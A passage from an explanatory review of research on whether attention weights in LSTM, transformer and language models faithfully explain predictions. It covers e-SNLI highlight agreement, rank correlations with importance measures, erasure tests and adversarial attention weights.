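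Premise F1 rose only to 22.2%. Thorne and colleagues suggest that such penalties work better when a sentence's label is closely tied to the labels of its individual words. In a film review, *awful* is evidence of a negative verdict wherever it appears, but in NLI, *swims* is evidence of a contradiction only when it conflicts with the hypothesis. Their network encodes the two sentences separately. They conclude that an explanation for NLI should compare pairs of words.

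Sparser attention can also concentrate on the wrong word. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) applied an entropy penalty to LSTM networks in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*. In one sentence pair, the premise describes two children on a rug with some wooden bricks, and the hypothesis is "Two children are on a rug". Under a strong penalty, attention fell only on *with* in the premise and *rug* in the hypothesis. The network's F-score for labelling pairs also dropped, from 0.815 to about 0.793.

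Encoder depth mattered more than the penalty in these experiments. Networks with three or five LSTM layers labelled pairs better than networks with one, but their attention matched the highlights less well. This may be because each extra layer mixes more of the sentence into each word's vector, leaving less that is specific to that word.

### High scores without evidence

In Thorne and colleagues' comparison, a tagger trained on both the highlights and the NLI labels scored best, with an F1 of 55.7% on the premise and 65.4% on the hypothesis. Stacey and colleagues later beat its hypothesis score by training attention weights on the highlights. But Thorne and colleagues found that their tagger favoured common words that annotators often mark, such as *man*, *woman*, *dog* and *people*.

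Such words rarely decide the label. Thorne and colleagues surveyed 250 SNLI pairs and found that the hypothesis kept all or part of the premise's subject phrase in 60% of them. If both sentences are about the same man, the word *man* doesn't help distinguish an entailment from a contradiction. Most of the words the tagger tends to pick are also missing from published lists of the words that best predict the labels. The tagger had learned which words annotators tend to mark, and it could score well on a pair without finding anything particular to that pair.

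*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025; first presented in 2021) tested a rule that needs no training on NLI. The rule scores each word by its similarity to the words of the other sentence and ignores function words. On entailment pairs, it matched annotators' highlights better than a trained LSTM network's attention weights did. The network put most of its weight on determiners, punctuation and similar tokens, while about 73% of the highlighted words were nouns, verbs or adjectives.

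The newest comparison on e-SNLI includes even simpler rules. Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026), in *Reading Why*, trained a small transformer with softmax attention as a point of comparison for a model that can run on optical or quantum hardware. They averaged the attention that each word received over all heads and layers, and took as many top words as the annotators had marked. Over 1,000 test pairs, these rankings gave the following results:

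| Ranking | Top words that annotators marked | Answers changed by deleting the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 54% | 34% |
| Integrated gradients | 47% | 31% |
| Last word first | 59% | 6–8% |
| Rarest content word of the hypothesis first | 58% | 21–24% |
| Random | 35% | 5–6% |

Attention matched the words people marked far better than chance, and better than integrated gradients, an importance measure that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. But ranking words from the end of the hypothesis backwards did better still, because annotators mostly mark late, rare words of the hypothesis. (The ranking also includes punctuation, which counts as marked if it is attached to a marked word.) The 54% for attention therefore doesn't show that it found the evidence in each pair. A word's position in the sentence doesn't explain the network's answer either, since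 the last column shows that deleting the final word rarely changed anything.

### Transformers and language models

The weak results for attention aren't limited to LSTMs. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, tested three open language models on 300 e-SNLI pairs. They selected as many words as the annotators had marked and computed F1 before and after fine-tuning the models on 5,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, the models labelled only 31% to 38% of pairs correctly. Selecting words at random gives an F1 of 26.5%.

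| Source of the selected words | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, before fine-tuning | 36.3 | 31.7 | 28.7 |
| Attention, after fine-tuning | 42.1 | 32.9 | 28.6 |
| Gradient, after fine-tuning | 49.7 | 46.6 | 44.6 |
| Gradient times input, after fine-tuning | 42.7 | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| The model's own list, after fine-tuning | 35.3 | 44.3 | 30.0 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved Llama-3's accuracy, but its attention still scored close to random. In all three models, the words selected by gradients matched the highlights more closely after fine-tuning. Attention can therefore look implausible even when a model has learned the task and its gradients select much more plausible words.

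The last row comes from asking the models to list the important words. For the premise "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and the hypothesis "There are ten children playing", annotators marked *five* and *ten*. Llama-3 listed *children* and *playing*, which appear in both sentences and have nothing to do with the contradiction.

Ranking words one at a time may be the wrong approach if the evidence lies in a relation between words. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, tested this with BERT and BART, another transformer, on SNLI and a fact-checking dataset. Rankings of single words, including those based on attention, often matched the human marks less well than random choices did. Rankings of pairs of words or phrases, one from each text, matched better, as Thorne and colleagues had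 hoped. However, deleting the top-ranked phrases changed the models' predictions less often than deleting the top single words, so the explanations that better matched the human marks had missed some of what the predictions depended on.

### Whether heat maps help their readers

Agreement with human highlights is only a proxy for usefulness to a reader, and two studies tested usefulness directly. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research articles by type of study. A transformer suggested the type, and the interface marked words in the abstract according to their attention weights. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' highest average rating for the marked words was around 3, while they rated the model's predicted probability above 4.

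Experts preferred attention weights displayed as coloured backgrounds or darker text to bars under each word, although bars show quantities more precisely. The classifier was right about 97% of the time, so the experts may have had little use for an explanation beyond its confidence. The study had only five participants and one task, so it can't show how useful attention is elsewhere.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran a larger experiment with 180 participants, using a network that classified bird photos. Participants saw its predictions with one of eight kinds of explanation or with none. Five kinds were heat maps laid over the photo. Akula and Zhu call these attention-based, but none shows a network's attention weights in the sense used for text, and one is LIME, which outperformed attention in Thorne and colleagues' comparison. The experiment therefore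 tests heat maps as a way to present explanations, whatever their source.

After a familiarization period, participants predicted which images the network would get right. Akula and Zhu measured justified positive trust as the share of correctly classified images that a participant expected the network to get right, and justified negative trust as the share of misclassified images that the participant expected it to get wrong. Their measure of reliance combines the two, so a participant who expects the network to get every image right doesn't receive a high score.

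None of the heat maps significantly improved trust or reliance compared with showing no explanation. Two other kinds of explanation did better. One names a concept that influenced the prediction, such as stripes for a zebra, and the other shows what would have to change in the image for the network to give a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 and that of the three alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

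In another test, Akula and Zhu showed participants predictions from three networks of differing reliability and asked them to rate each network's reliability. They used only images that all three networks had classified correctly, so participants could tell the networks apart only by their explanations. People who saw heat maps did no better than people who saw no explanation.

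## Whether attention agrees with measures of word importance

Human highlights can't test faithfulness, so researchers also compare attention with importance measures, which score each word by how much it affects the network's output. If attention weights show what a network relied on, words with high weights should have high importance scores. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, checked this for the recurrent networks of the time and found that ranking words by attention agreed only weakly with ranking them by importance.

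### Gradient and leave-one-out importance

Jain and Wallace used two importance measures. To compute leave-one-out importance, they deleted the word at position t, ran the network again on the shortened text, and recorded how far its output probabilities had moved:

Δₜ = ½ Σᵧ |p(y | text without word t) − p(y | full text)|

The sum runs over the labels y, and halving it keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a network gives the pair about the swimming dog probabilities of 0.75 for contradiction, 0.15 for neutral and 0.10 for entailment. Without *swims*, they become 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The changes are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.20, which add up to 0.90, so *swims* has an importance of 0.45.

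Gradient importance relies on calculus instead of deletion. Each word enters the network as a vector xₜ, and the measure is the rate at which the output y changes as that vector grows or shrinks slightly, ignoring the sign:

gₜ = |xₜ · ∂y/∂xₜ|

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing these gradients, so the gradients leave out the fact that changing a word can also change how much attention it and the other words receive. They argued that a heat map shows one particular set of weights, so it makes sense to measure how much each word matters given those weights. Leave-one-out importance includes changes in attention, because the network computes new weights for the shortened text.

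The two measures can disagree even in a network small enough to work out by hand. In the toy example, *swims*, *dog* and *camera* had the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Let the output be the first coordinate of their weighted average, which is 0.76, and assume that no vector contains anything from neighbouring words. Taking leave-one-out importance as the size of the change in this output, the scores are:

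| Word | Attention weight | Gradient importance | Leave-one-out importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *swims* | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| *dog* | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| *camera* | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

*Dog* has a gradient importance of zero because its vector adds nothing to the first coordinate. But deleting *dog* shifts its share of the average to the other two words, whose vectors do add to that coordinate, so the output rises from 0.76 to 1. Both scores are correct because they measure different things.

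### Kendall's tau

To compare two rankings, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau. It considers every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the same word of the pair higher. If there are no ties, and the rankings agree on C pairs and disagree on D, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have a tau of −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. In the toy example, attention and leave-one-out importance put all three pairs of words in the same order, so tau is 1. Attention and gradient importance put two pairs in the same order but reverse *dog* and *camera*, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

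The share of pairs on which two rankings agree is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.40 therefore means that the two rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

### Jain and Wallace's correlations

Jain and Wallace trained networks on ten datasets, including film reviews, newsgroup posts, hospital discharge notes, questions about news articles, and SNLI. Each network had an encoder, one attention layer and a final layer that turned the attention-weighted average into a prediction. The main encoder was a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions with LSTMs. For comparison, they trained networks with an "average" encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, so no information passes between words before the attention layer.

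In Jain and Wallace's SNLI experiments, the network computed one set of attention weights per pair, covering only the words of the premise, as in the simpler attention model of Rocktäschel and colleagues. The words of the hypothesis, which often reveal the label, therefore had no weights to compare with measures of importance. Jain and Wallace also left out models such as Parikh's, so their results apply to heat maps over a premise and not to alignment grids.

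The table shows the mean tau between attention and each importance measure for some of the datasets. Cells with two figures give one for each of the dataset's two classes.

| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, average encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, neutral | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| SNLI, entailment | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
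| IMDB film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Discharge notes (diabetes) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |

With a BiLSTM, attention and the importance measures ordered 68% to 72% of the word pairs in SNLI premises the same way. Agreement varied widely between premises, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. On the newsgroup posts, attention was barely better than chance at predicting the order of importance, although the network classified the posts well, with an F1 of 0.94.

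Jain and Wallace also counted how often the correlation was statistically significant, but that count depends heavily on text length. On SNLI, the correlation with gradients was significant in about half the cases. On the diabetes notes, which average more than 1,800 words, it was significant in every case, even though tau was about the same.

Agreement was much higher with the average encoder, and Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM was the problem, because its vectors mix in information from the whole text. But some of the increase follows from the arithmetic. If the vectors don't mix and the weights stay fixed, a word's gradient importance is its attention weight αₜ multiplied by a factor that depends on its vector. Leave-one-out importance works similarly. If c is the weighted average and hₜ the vector at position t, deleting the word moves the average by

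αₜ (c − hₜ) / (1 − αₜ)

In such a network, both measures contain the attention weight, so they are likely to correlate with it. With a BiLSTM, deleting a word also changes the vectors at the other positions, so this simple relation no longer holds.

Jain and Wallace then compared the importance measures with each other. Averaged over the datasets, the tau between gradient and leave-one-out importance was more than 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out importance, and about 0.25 higher than the tau between attention and gradients. This suggests that attention is the outlier. The only exception was SNLI, where the two importance measures agreed with each other no better than leave-one-out importance agreed with attention. For NLI, then, their results show weak agreement among all three measures, not just between attention and the other two.

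### Erasing weights at the attention layer

If the encoder spreads a word's information over the whole text, attention may correctly rank the importance of the encoder's vectors but not of the words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, therefore used an easier test, which checked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain.

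They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the rest of the network. Without the rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero, and the final layer would receive inputs unlike any in its training. In the toy example, setting the weight of *swims* to zero leaves *dog* with a weight of 0.73 and *camera* with 0.27. In a network with a BiLSTM, the vectors at other positions still contain information about a word after its weight is set to zero, so this isn't the same as deleting the word.

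Serrano and Smith didn't test NLI. Their networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings that came with reviews on IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some of the networks were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and a final one over the sentences. In these, Serrano and Smith erased the sentence with the highest weight and, separately, another sentence chosen at random. For the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith report how often each erasure changed the network's decision, as a percentage of test texts:

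| Dataset | Only the top sentence changed it | Only the random sentence changed it | Both did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

The weights are clearly informative. Texts where erasing the top-weighted sentence changed the model's decision but erasing a random one did not outnumbered the reverse by nearly three to one on Amazon and almost nine to one on IMDB. But in 86% to 91% of texts, erasing the top sentence did not change the decision. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these networks typically had ten or fewer sentences to weight.

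One likely reason is redundancy. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to identify the topic. Erasing one of them then doesn't change the decision, even if the network used it. Leave-one-out importance has the same limitation, so a low score doesn't prove that a word was irrelevant.

Serrano and Smith therefore also erased items cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared attention with a random order and with two orders based on gradients. One ranked items by the rate at which the probability of the chosen label rises with each attention weight, and the other by that rate multiplied by the weight itself. The ideal comparison would have been with the smallest set of items that changes the decision, but finding that set means trying every combination, and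 even 20 sentences have more than a million combinations.

Erasing in order of attention often changed the decision with fewer erasures than erasing in random order, but the gradient order usually needed fewer still. In ten of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order found a smaller set that changed the decision than the attention order did for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In the networks without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

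The gradient's advantage came from texts that needed several erasures. When Serrano and Smith erased only the top-ranked item, attention's choice changed more decisions than the gradient's in 14 of the 24 networks, so attention was often better at identifying a single influential item. Attention also did slightly better than integrated gradients in Tongloy and colleagues' deletion test on e-SNLI.

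The cumulative test also gives the gradient an advantage that has little to do with importance. The gradient has a sign, so it puts items that support the chosen label first and items that count against it last. Attention weights have no sign. Suppose a network gives a high weight to a sentence praising the staff but still predicts two stars because of everything else in the review. Erasing the praise makes two stars more certain, so the attention order has wasted an erasure, even though the sentence had a real effect on the output. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might identify the items with the most influence on any label, which their test doesn't measure. (Jain and Wallace's gradients ignore the sign, so this objection doesn't apply to their correlations.)

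No order of erasing words reliably produced short explanations. In the networks that had recurrent encoders and weighted all the words of a text at once, Serrano and Smith often had to erase a large share of the words before the decision changed. The texts were around a hundred words or longer, so a list of most of their words wouldn't explain much, even if no shorter list existed.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, whose attention weights did far better than gradients on SNLI. But Jiang and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked alignments are enough to preserve a prediction, while Serrano and Smith tested whether the network needs the top-ranked items. When a text repeats the same evidence, a ranking can easily pass the first test and fail the second.

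### What a tau of 0.40 can hide

Jain and Wallace's correlations are weaker evidence against attention than they seem, because tau counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. Their SNLI texts average 14 words, which form 91 pairs. Suppose attention and gradient importance always rank the same three words highest, in the same order, but order the other 11 at random. A heat map of those attention weights would be quite a good explanation, since it would always pick out the three most important words. The other 11 words form 55 pairs, on which agreements and disagreements should roughly cancel out. The two rankings agree on the remaining 36 pairs, so the expected tau is 36/91, or 0.40, which is about the same as their figure for SNLI.

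The problem is worse in longer texts. The newsgroup posts average 115 words, and at that length two rankings that agreed perfectly on the top five words but were random on the rest would have a tau of only about 0.09.

Tau can also be high for a bad heat map. If two rankings of 14 words are identical except that the word ranked most important in one comes last in the other, tau is still 0.71.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that noise from irrelevant words may lower tau, but they doubt that this explains their results. The same noise should also lower the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out importance, yet on most datasets these two measures agree with each other much better than with attention. It should also affect networks with the average encoder, but their tau between attention and leave-one-out importance is about 0.375 higher than with a BiLSTM.

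Neither reply is conclusive for NLI. SNLI is the exception to the first, since the two importance measures didn't agree especially well there. The comparison with the average encoder is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures contain the attention weight in that network. This tends to put even the unimportant words in the same order, so those words add less noise than they would with a BiLSTM. For the other datasets, the better agreement between the two importance measures is still a reasonable argument that attention misses something they both capture.

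Jain and Wallace accept that agreement might be strong for only the most important words. But it is hard to decide how many words to count, and the measured agreement also depends on whether their order matters. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of text summarization, compares attention with DeepLIFT, which measures importance by comparing the network's internal activations with those for a reference input. On a dataset of long news articles, the two methods shared 60% of their top 11 features. But a stricter score for the top ten, which also takes order into account, was only 0.07.

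### When the importance measures disagree

A low tau counts against attention only if the other ranking is right. Jain and Wallace say they don't regard gradient or leave-one-out importance as ground truth, and they admit that any threshold for a strong enough correlation is subjective. They argue only that these measures have a clear meaning, that attention agrees poorly with more than one of them, and that this should make people cautious about heat maps.

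Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeated the comparison with newer measures. They trained BiLSTM networks like Jain and Wallace's and also DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. DistilBERT has many sets of attention weights, so they combined them with attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through the layers to estimate how much each input word contributes to the position that the classifier uses. The table gives some of the mean taus for SNLI and for IMDB film reviews:

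| Rankings compared | SNLI, BiLSTM | SNLI, DistilBERT | IMDB, BiLSTM | IMDB, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

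For a BiLSTM on film reviews, the three importance measures (LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT) agree well with each other and poorly with attention. On SNLI, they agree no better with each other than with attention, and the highest agreement in both SNLI columns is between attention and DeepLIFT. If weak agreement proved attention unfaithful on SNLI, it would also prove the three measures unfaithful.

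The pattern for DistilBERT extends beyond SNLI. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop paper on the same experiments, gives averages over five datasets. In the BiLSTM networks, the importance measures had an average tau of 0.43 with each other and 0.18 with attention. In DistilBERT, these figures were 0.11 and 0.17, so the measures agreed slightly better with attention than with each other.

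That paper also suggests why a BiLSTM's attention might be a poor guide to word importance on SNLI. The network labelled 80.7% of pairs correctly with learned attention weights and 80.4% when every word had the same weight. If the network does almost as well without learned weights, there is little reason to expect them to show which words its answers depend on. DistilBERT depended much more on its learned weights, since equal weights reduced its accuracy from 87.1% to 77.0%.

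Measures can agree because they share a method of calculation, whether or not that calculation is accurate, so strong agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either. Neely and colleagues included two approximations of SHAP, a method that uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the input words. One builds on integrated gradients and the other on DeepLIFT. For the BiLSTM on SNLI, each had a tau of about 0.6 with the method it builds on but only 0.22 with the other, although both are supposed to approximate the same quantity.

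Neely and colleagues also question whether there is one correct ranking. If the words *swims* and *sleeping* together make a pair of sentences contradictory, it is unclear which word should rank higher, and two methods could order them differently without either being wrong. A low tau also doesn't always correspond to a visible difference. For one sentence from a film review, the average tau between methods was 0.01, yet nearly all the methods highlighted the word *technically*.

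Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every measure of this kind depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent or which reference input to compare with. They say that asking which of two measures is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. In the toy example, *dog* was irrelevant if its attention weight stayed fixed and fairly important if the other words could take over its weight.

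The correlations rule out a common way of reading attention, though they don't establish that attention is unfaithful. Someone who takes a dark word on a heat map to mean that deleting the word would change the answer is making a claim about leave-one-out importance, and a BiLSTM's attention weights are an unreliable guide to that. Jain and Wallace also have a separate argument that doesn't depend on tau, based on shuffled and adversarial weights that often leave the prediction almost unchanged.

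Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. In 2021, they proposed direct diagnostic tests instead. In 2022, they suggested trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. Human checks may help researchers choose a readable display, but they can't replace a test of faithfulness.

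Another approach is to choose one definition of importance and test how well attention can predict it. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, did this for language models, defining a passage's importance by how much deleting it lowers the probability of the model's response. Averaging the attention weights over all heads was often quite inaccurate. They then gave each head its own coefficient and fitted the coefficients to the measured effects of random deletions. On new texts, the resulting scores were about as accurate as those from methods that make many deletions for every text. The attention weights therefore contained much of the information needed to predict the effects of deletion, but a plain average over the heads obscured it.

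## Whether different attention weights could give the same prediction

Jain and Wallace also showed that a network can often make the same prediction with very different attention weights. This argument doesn't depend on any other importance measure.

Jain and Wallace open with a film review containing the words "what a waste of time". On a scale from 0 for negative to 1 for positive, the network gives the review 0.01, and the heat map of its attention weights is darkest over *waste*. Jain and Wallace then gave the network new attention weights that fall mainly on *was*, without changing anything else. The score was still 0.01, although someone who saw only the second heat map would think that *was* had determined the score.

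### The exclusivity argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who presents a heat map as the explanation of a prediction claims that the words with high weights were responsible for it.
2. If very different weights would have given the same prediction, those words were not uniquely responsible for it.
3. Very different weights that give the same prediction usually exist and are easy to find.

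Jain and Wallace conclude that such a heat map is misleading. Their argument requires an explanation to be exclusive, meaning that no very different set of attention weights would yield the same prediction. But the argument moves from words being responsible for the prediction in the first premise to their being uniquely responsible in the second. The conclusion follows only if an explanation has to identify the one set of words that could have produced the prediction. Critics have disputed this step. They have also disputed the third premise, because it may matter how one obtains the alternative weights.

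The toy example fails the exclusivity requirement. If the network's output is the first coordinate of the weighted average, *swims* and *camera* each contribute a 1 and *dog* contributes a 0, so the output depends only on the combined weight of *swims* and *camera*. If they swap weights, so that *swims* has 0.09 and *camera* has 0.67, the output is still 0.76, but the heat map is now darkest over *camera*.

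Larger networks have even more room for alternatives. In Jain and Wallace's networks, the score for a label is a weighted sum,

score = Σₜ αₜsₜ

where sₜ is the score the label would get if position t had all the weight. A final function turns the scores into probabilities. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so 178 weights can vary independently, and the last one follows from the rest. Keeping one score constant removes only one of these 178 degrees of freedom. With the three labels of NLI, the probabilities depend on two differences between scores, so a premise of 14 words still has 11 degrees of freedom.

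We should therefore expect other weights to give the same prediction. Because weights can't be negative, how different they can be depends on the words' values of s. If one word has an s of 10 and all the others have 0, a score of 9 requires a weight of 0.9 on that word, so the heat map can't look very different. If all the words have about the same s, any weights give about the same score.

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

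Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights among its positions at random 100 times, without changing the vectors there. They measured how much each shuffle changed the output using the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability and which they also used for leave-one-out importance. They then took the median of the 100 results.

For the film review, the median change was 0.006. Across the datasets, many texts had a small median change even when one word had a very high weight, which is when a heat map looks most decisive. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) suggest that this happens because the vectors an LSTM produces for the words of one text tend to point in similar directions, so very different weights can still give similar averages.

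A small median can hide exceptions, since nearly half of the shuffles could change the output a great deal. Random shuffles are also unlikely to find the most different weights that preserve a prediction. Jain and Wallace therefore searched for such weights directly and called them adversarial attention. To compare two sets of weights, α and β, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σₜ αₜ log(αₜ / mₜ) + ½ Σₜ βₜ log(βₜ / mₜ), where mₜ = (αₜ + βₜ) / 2

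The divergence is 0 if the two sets are identical and reaches its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. In the toy example, swapping the weights of *swims* and *camera* gives a divergence of 0.25. Moving all the weight of *swims* to *camera* gives 0.38, the largest divergence possible without changing the output.

The search looks for k alternatives, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that differ as much as possible from the original weights α and from each other. It maximizes

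Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + [1 / k(k − 1)] Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

on the condition that, for every i,

TVD(ŷ(α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε

Here ŷ(α) is the network's output with weights α, and ε is the largest change in output that still counts as the same prediction. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes can add up over many possible answers. In practice, they replaced the strict condition with a penalty for exceeding ε. For each text, they recorded the largest divergence among the alternatives that stayed within ε.

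That divergence was often close to 0.69, so the alternative weights fell on almost entirely different words. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the original weights were high. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a man standing outside an ice cream shop and holding his bike, and the hypothesis is "a man is running on foot". Replacing the premise weights with adversarial ones changed the output by just 0.002.

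The main exception was the task of recognizing diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the original ones. Jain and Wallace think that a few words are very reliable signs of the disease, so the prediction changes greatly if the network doesn't attend to them. This is like the case of the single word with an s of 10. For patients without diabetes, the search easily found very different weights.

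One would expect that difference between the two classes if the negative answer rests on the absence of any sign of the disease, because no particular word would then deserve the weight. Neutral pairs in NLI may be similar, since they often depend on what the premise leaves out. If so, we can infer little from a failed exclusivity test on a neutral pair about whether attention would identify the evidence for a contradiction.

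### Objections to replacing the weights

In a reply later the same year, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that a network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of its parts, so the weights are not free inputs. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from this component and searched for new ones separately for each text, so they did not show that any single trained network would produce their alternatives.

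In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) gave every word of an IMDB review the same weight. A network trained with equal weights from the start was only 0.8 points less accurate than one with learned attention. Imposing equal weights on a network already trained with attention lowered its accuracy by 6.3 points, because the rest of the network had adapted to the weights it normally received.

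Jain and Wallace had themselves acknowledged that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the network's attention component. Bibal and colleagues describe two later papers that go further. Ju and colleagues argue that a network with manipulated weights no longer counts as a trained model, which makes the manipulation meaningless. Grimsley and colleagues argue that nobody can isolate the link between attention and output from the rest of the network, so attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation. The second argument undermines the swapping experiments, but it also gives little support to heat maps.

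Sarthak Jain answered the objection in a blog post, and he and Sarah Wiegreffe list his reply in their joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023). He agreed that researchers should study the whole attention model rather than the weights for one text, but asked why they then show heat maps for a handful of examples. A heat map presents the weights for one text by themselves, so anyone who relies on this objection should also be wary of the usual way of displaying attention.

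Wiegreffe and Pinter's other main objection is that attention can provide an explanation of a prediction without providing the only one. Suppose a premise says that a dog is swimming and splashing, and the hypothesis says that it is asleep. Either *swimming* or *splashing* is enough for a contradiction, so a network might give the same answer whichever word gets the weight. A heat map that highlights only *swimming* isn't false just because another map could have highlighted *splashing*.

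Jain accepted that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. "Attention is not Explanation" says that a model should highlight all the explanations in such cases, though it acknowledges that some users might be satisfied with a single sufficient one.

The objection works well for the swimming and splashing dog, but it is less convincing for the film review, because *was* isn't a second reason to think that the review is negative. More likely, the BiLSTM's vector at *was* contains information from other words, including *waste*. If so, the second heat map isn't really a rival explanation. But the first is no more reliable, since the vector at *waste* also contains information from other words.

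### Four tests of attention in classifiers

Wiegreffe and Pinter also complained that Jain and Wallace gave no baseline for how much attention weights normally vary. They proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTM networks like Jain and Wallace's, using only datasets with two labels. In the first, they checked whether attention improved the predictions at all by training networks that gave every word the same weight. The table shows the F1 of each network on the positive class:

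| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (sentences with positive or negative sentiment) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On the last three datasets, learned attention made little or no difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from their other tests and kept SST as a borderline case. They argue that if a network doesn't need attention, being able to change its attention weights freely is not evidence against attention in general. This removes some of Jain and Wallace's evidence, but it doesn't justify using heat maps as explanations on those datasets, because the maps show weights that the networks could have done without.

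For the second test, they trained eight networks on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting values for training. On SST, the attention weights were surprisingly similar across seeds. On diabetes, they varied widely for patients without the disease, so finding different weights there through an adversarial search isn't very impressive.

This baseline is useful for judging an adversary, but variation between seeds can also count against attention as an explanation. If two ordinary training runs give similar predictions but different heat maps, a user who sees one map cannot tell that the other was just as likely. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that high variation between seeds supports this reading.

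The third test replaces Jain and Wallace's separate searches with a complete adversarial network. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it to imitate the predictions of the original network while attending to different words. For each text, the training minimizes

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷₒ) − λ Σₜ αₐₜ log(αₐₜ / αₒₜ)

where a stands for the adversary and o for the original. The first term penalizes different predictions, and the second rewards different attention weights, with λ controlling the size of the reward. Because one network now has to produce the weights for every text, it has much less freedom than a search that starts afresh each time.

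Such adversaries exist. The table gives the best F1 among those whose weights differed from the original by an average divergence of more than 0.4:

| Dataset | Adversary's F1 | Average change in output (TVD) | Average divergence of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

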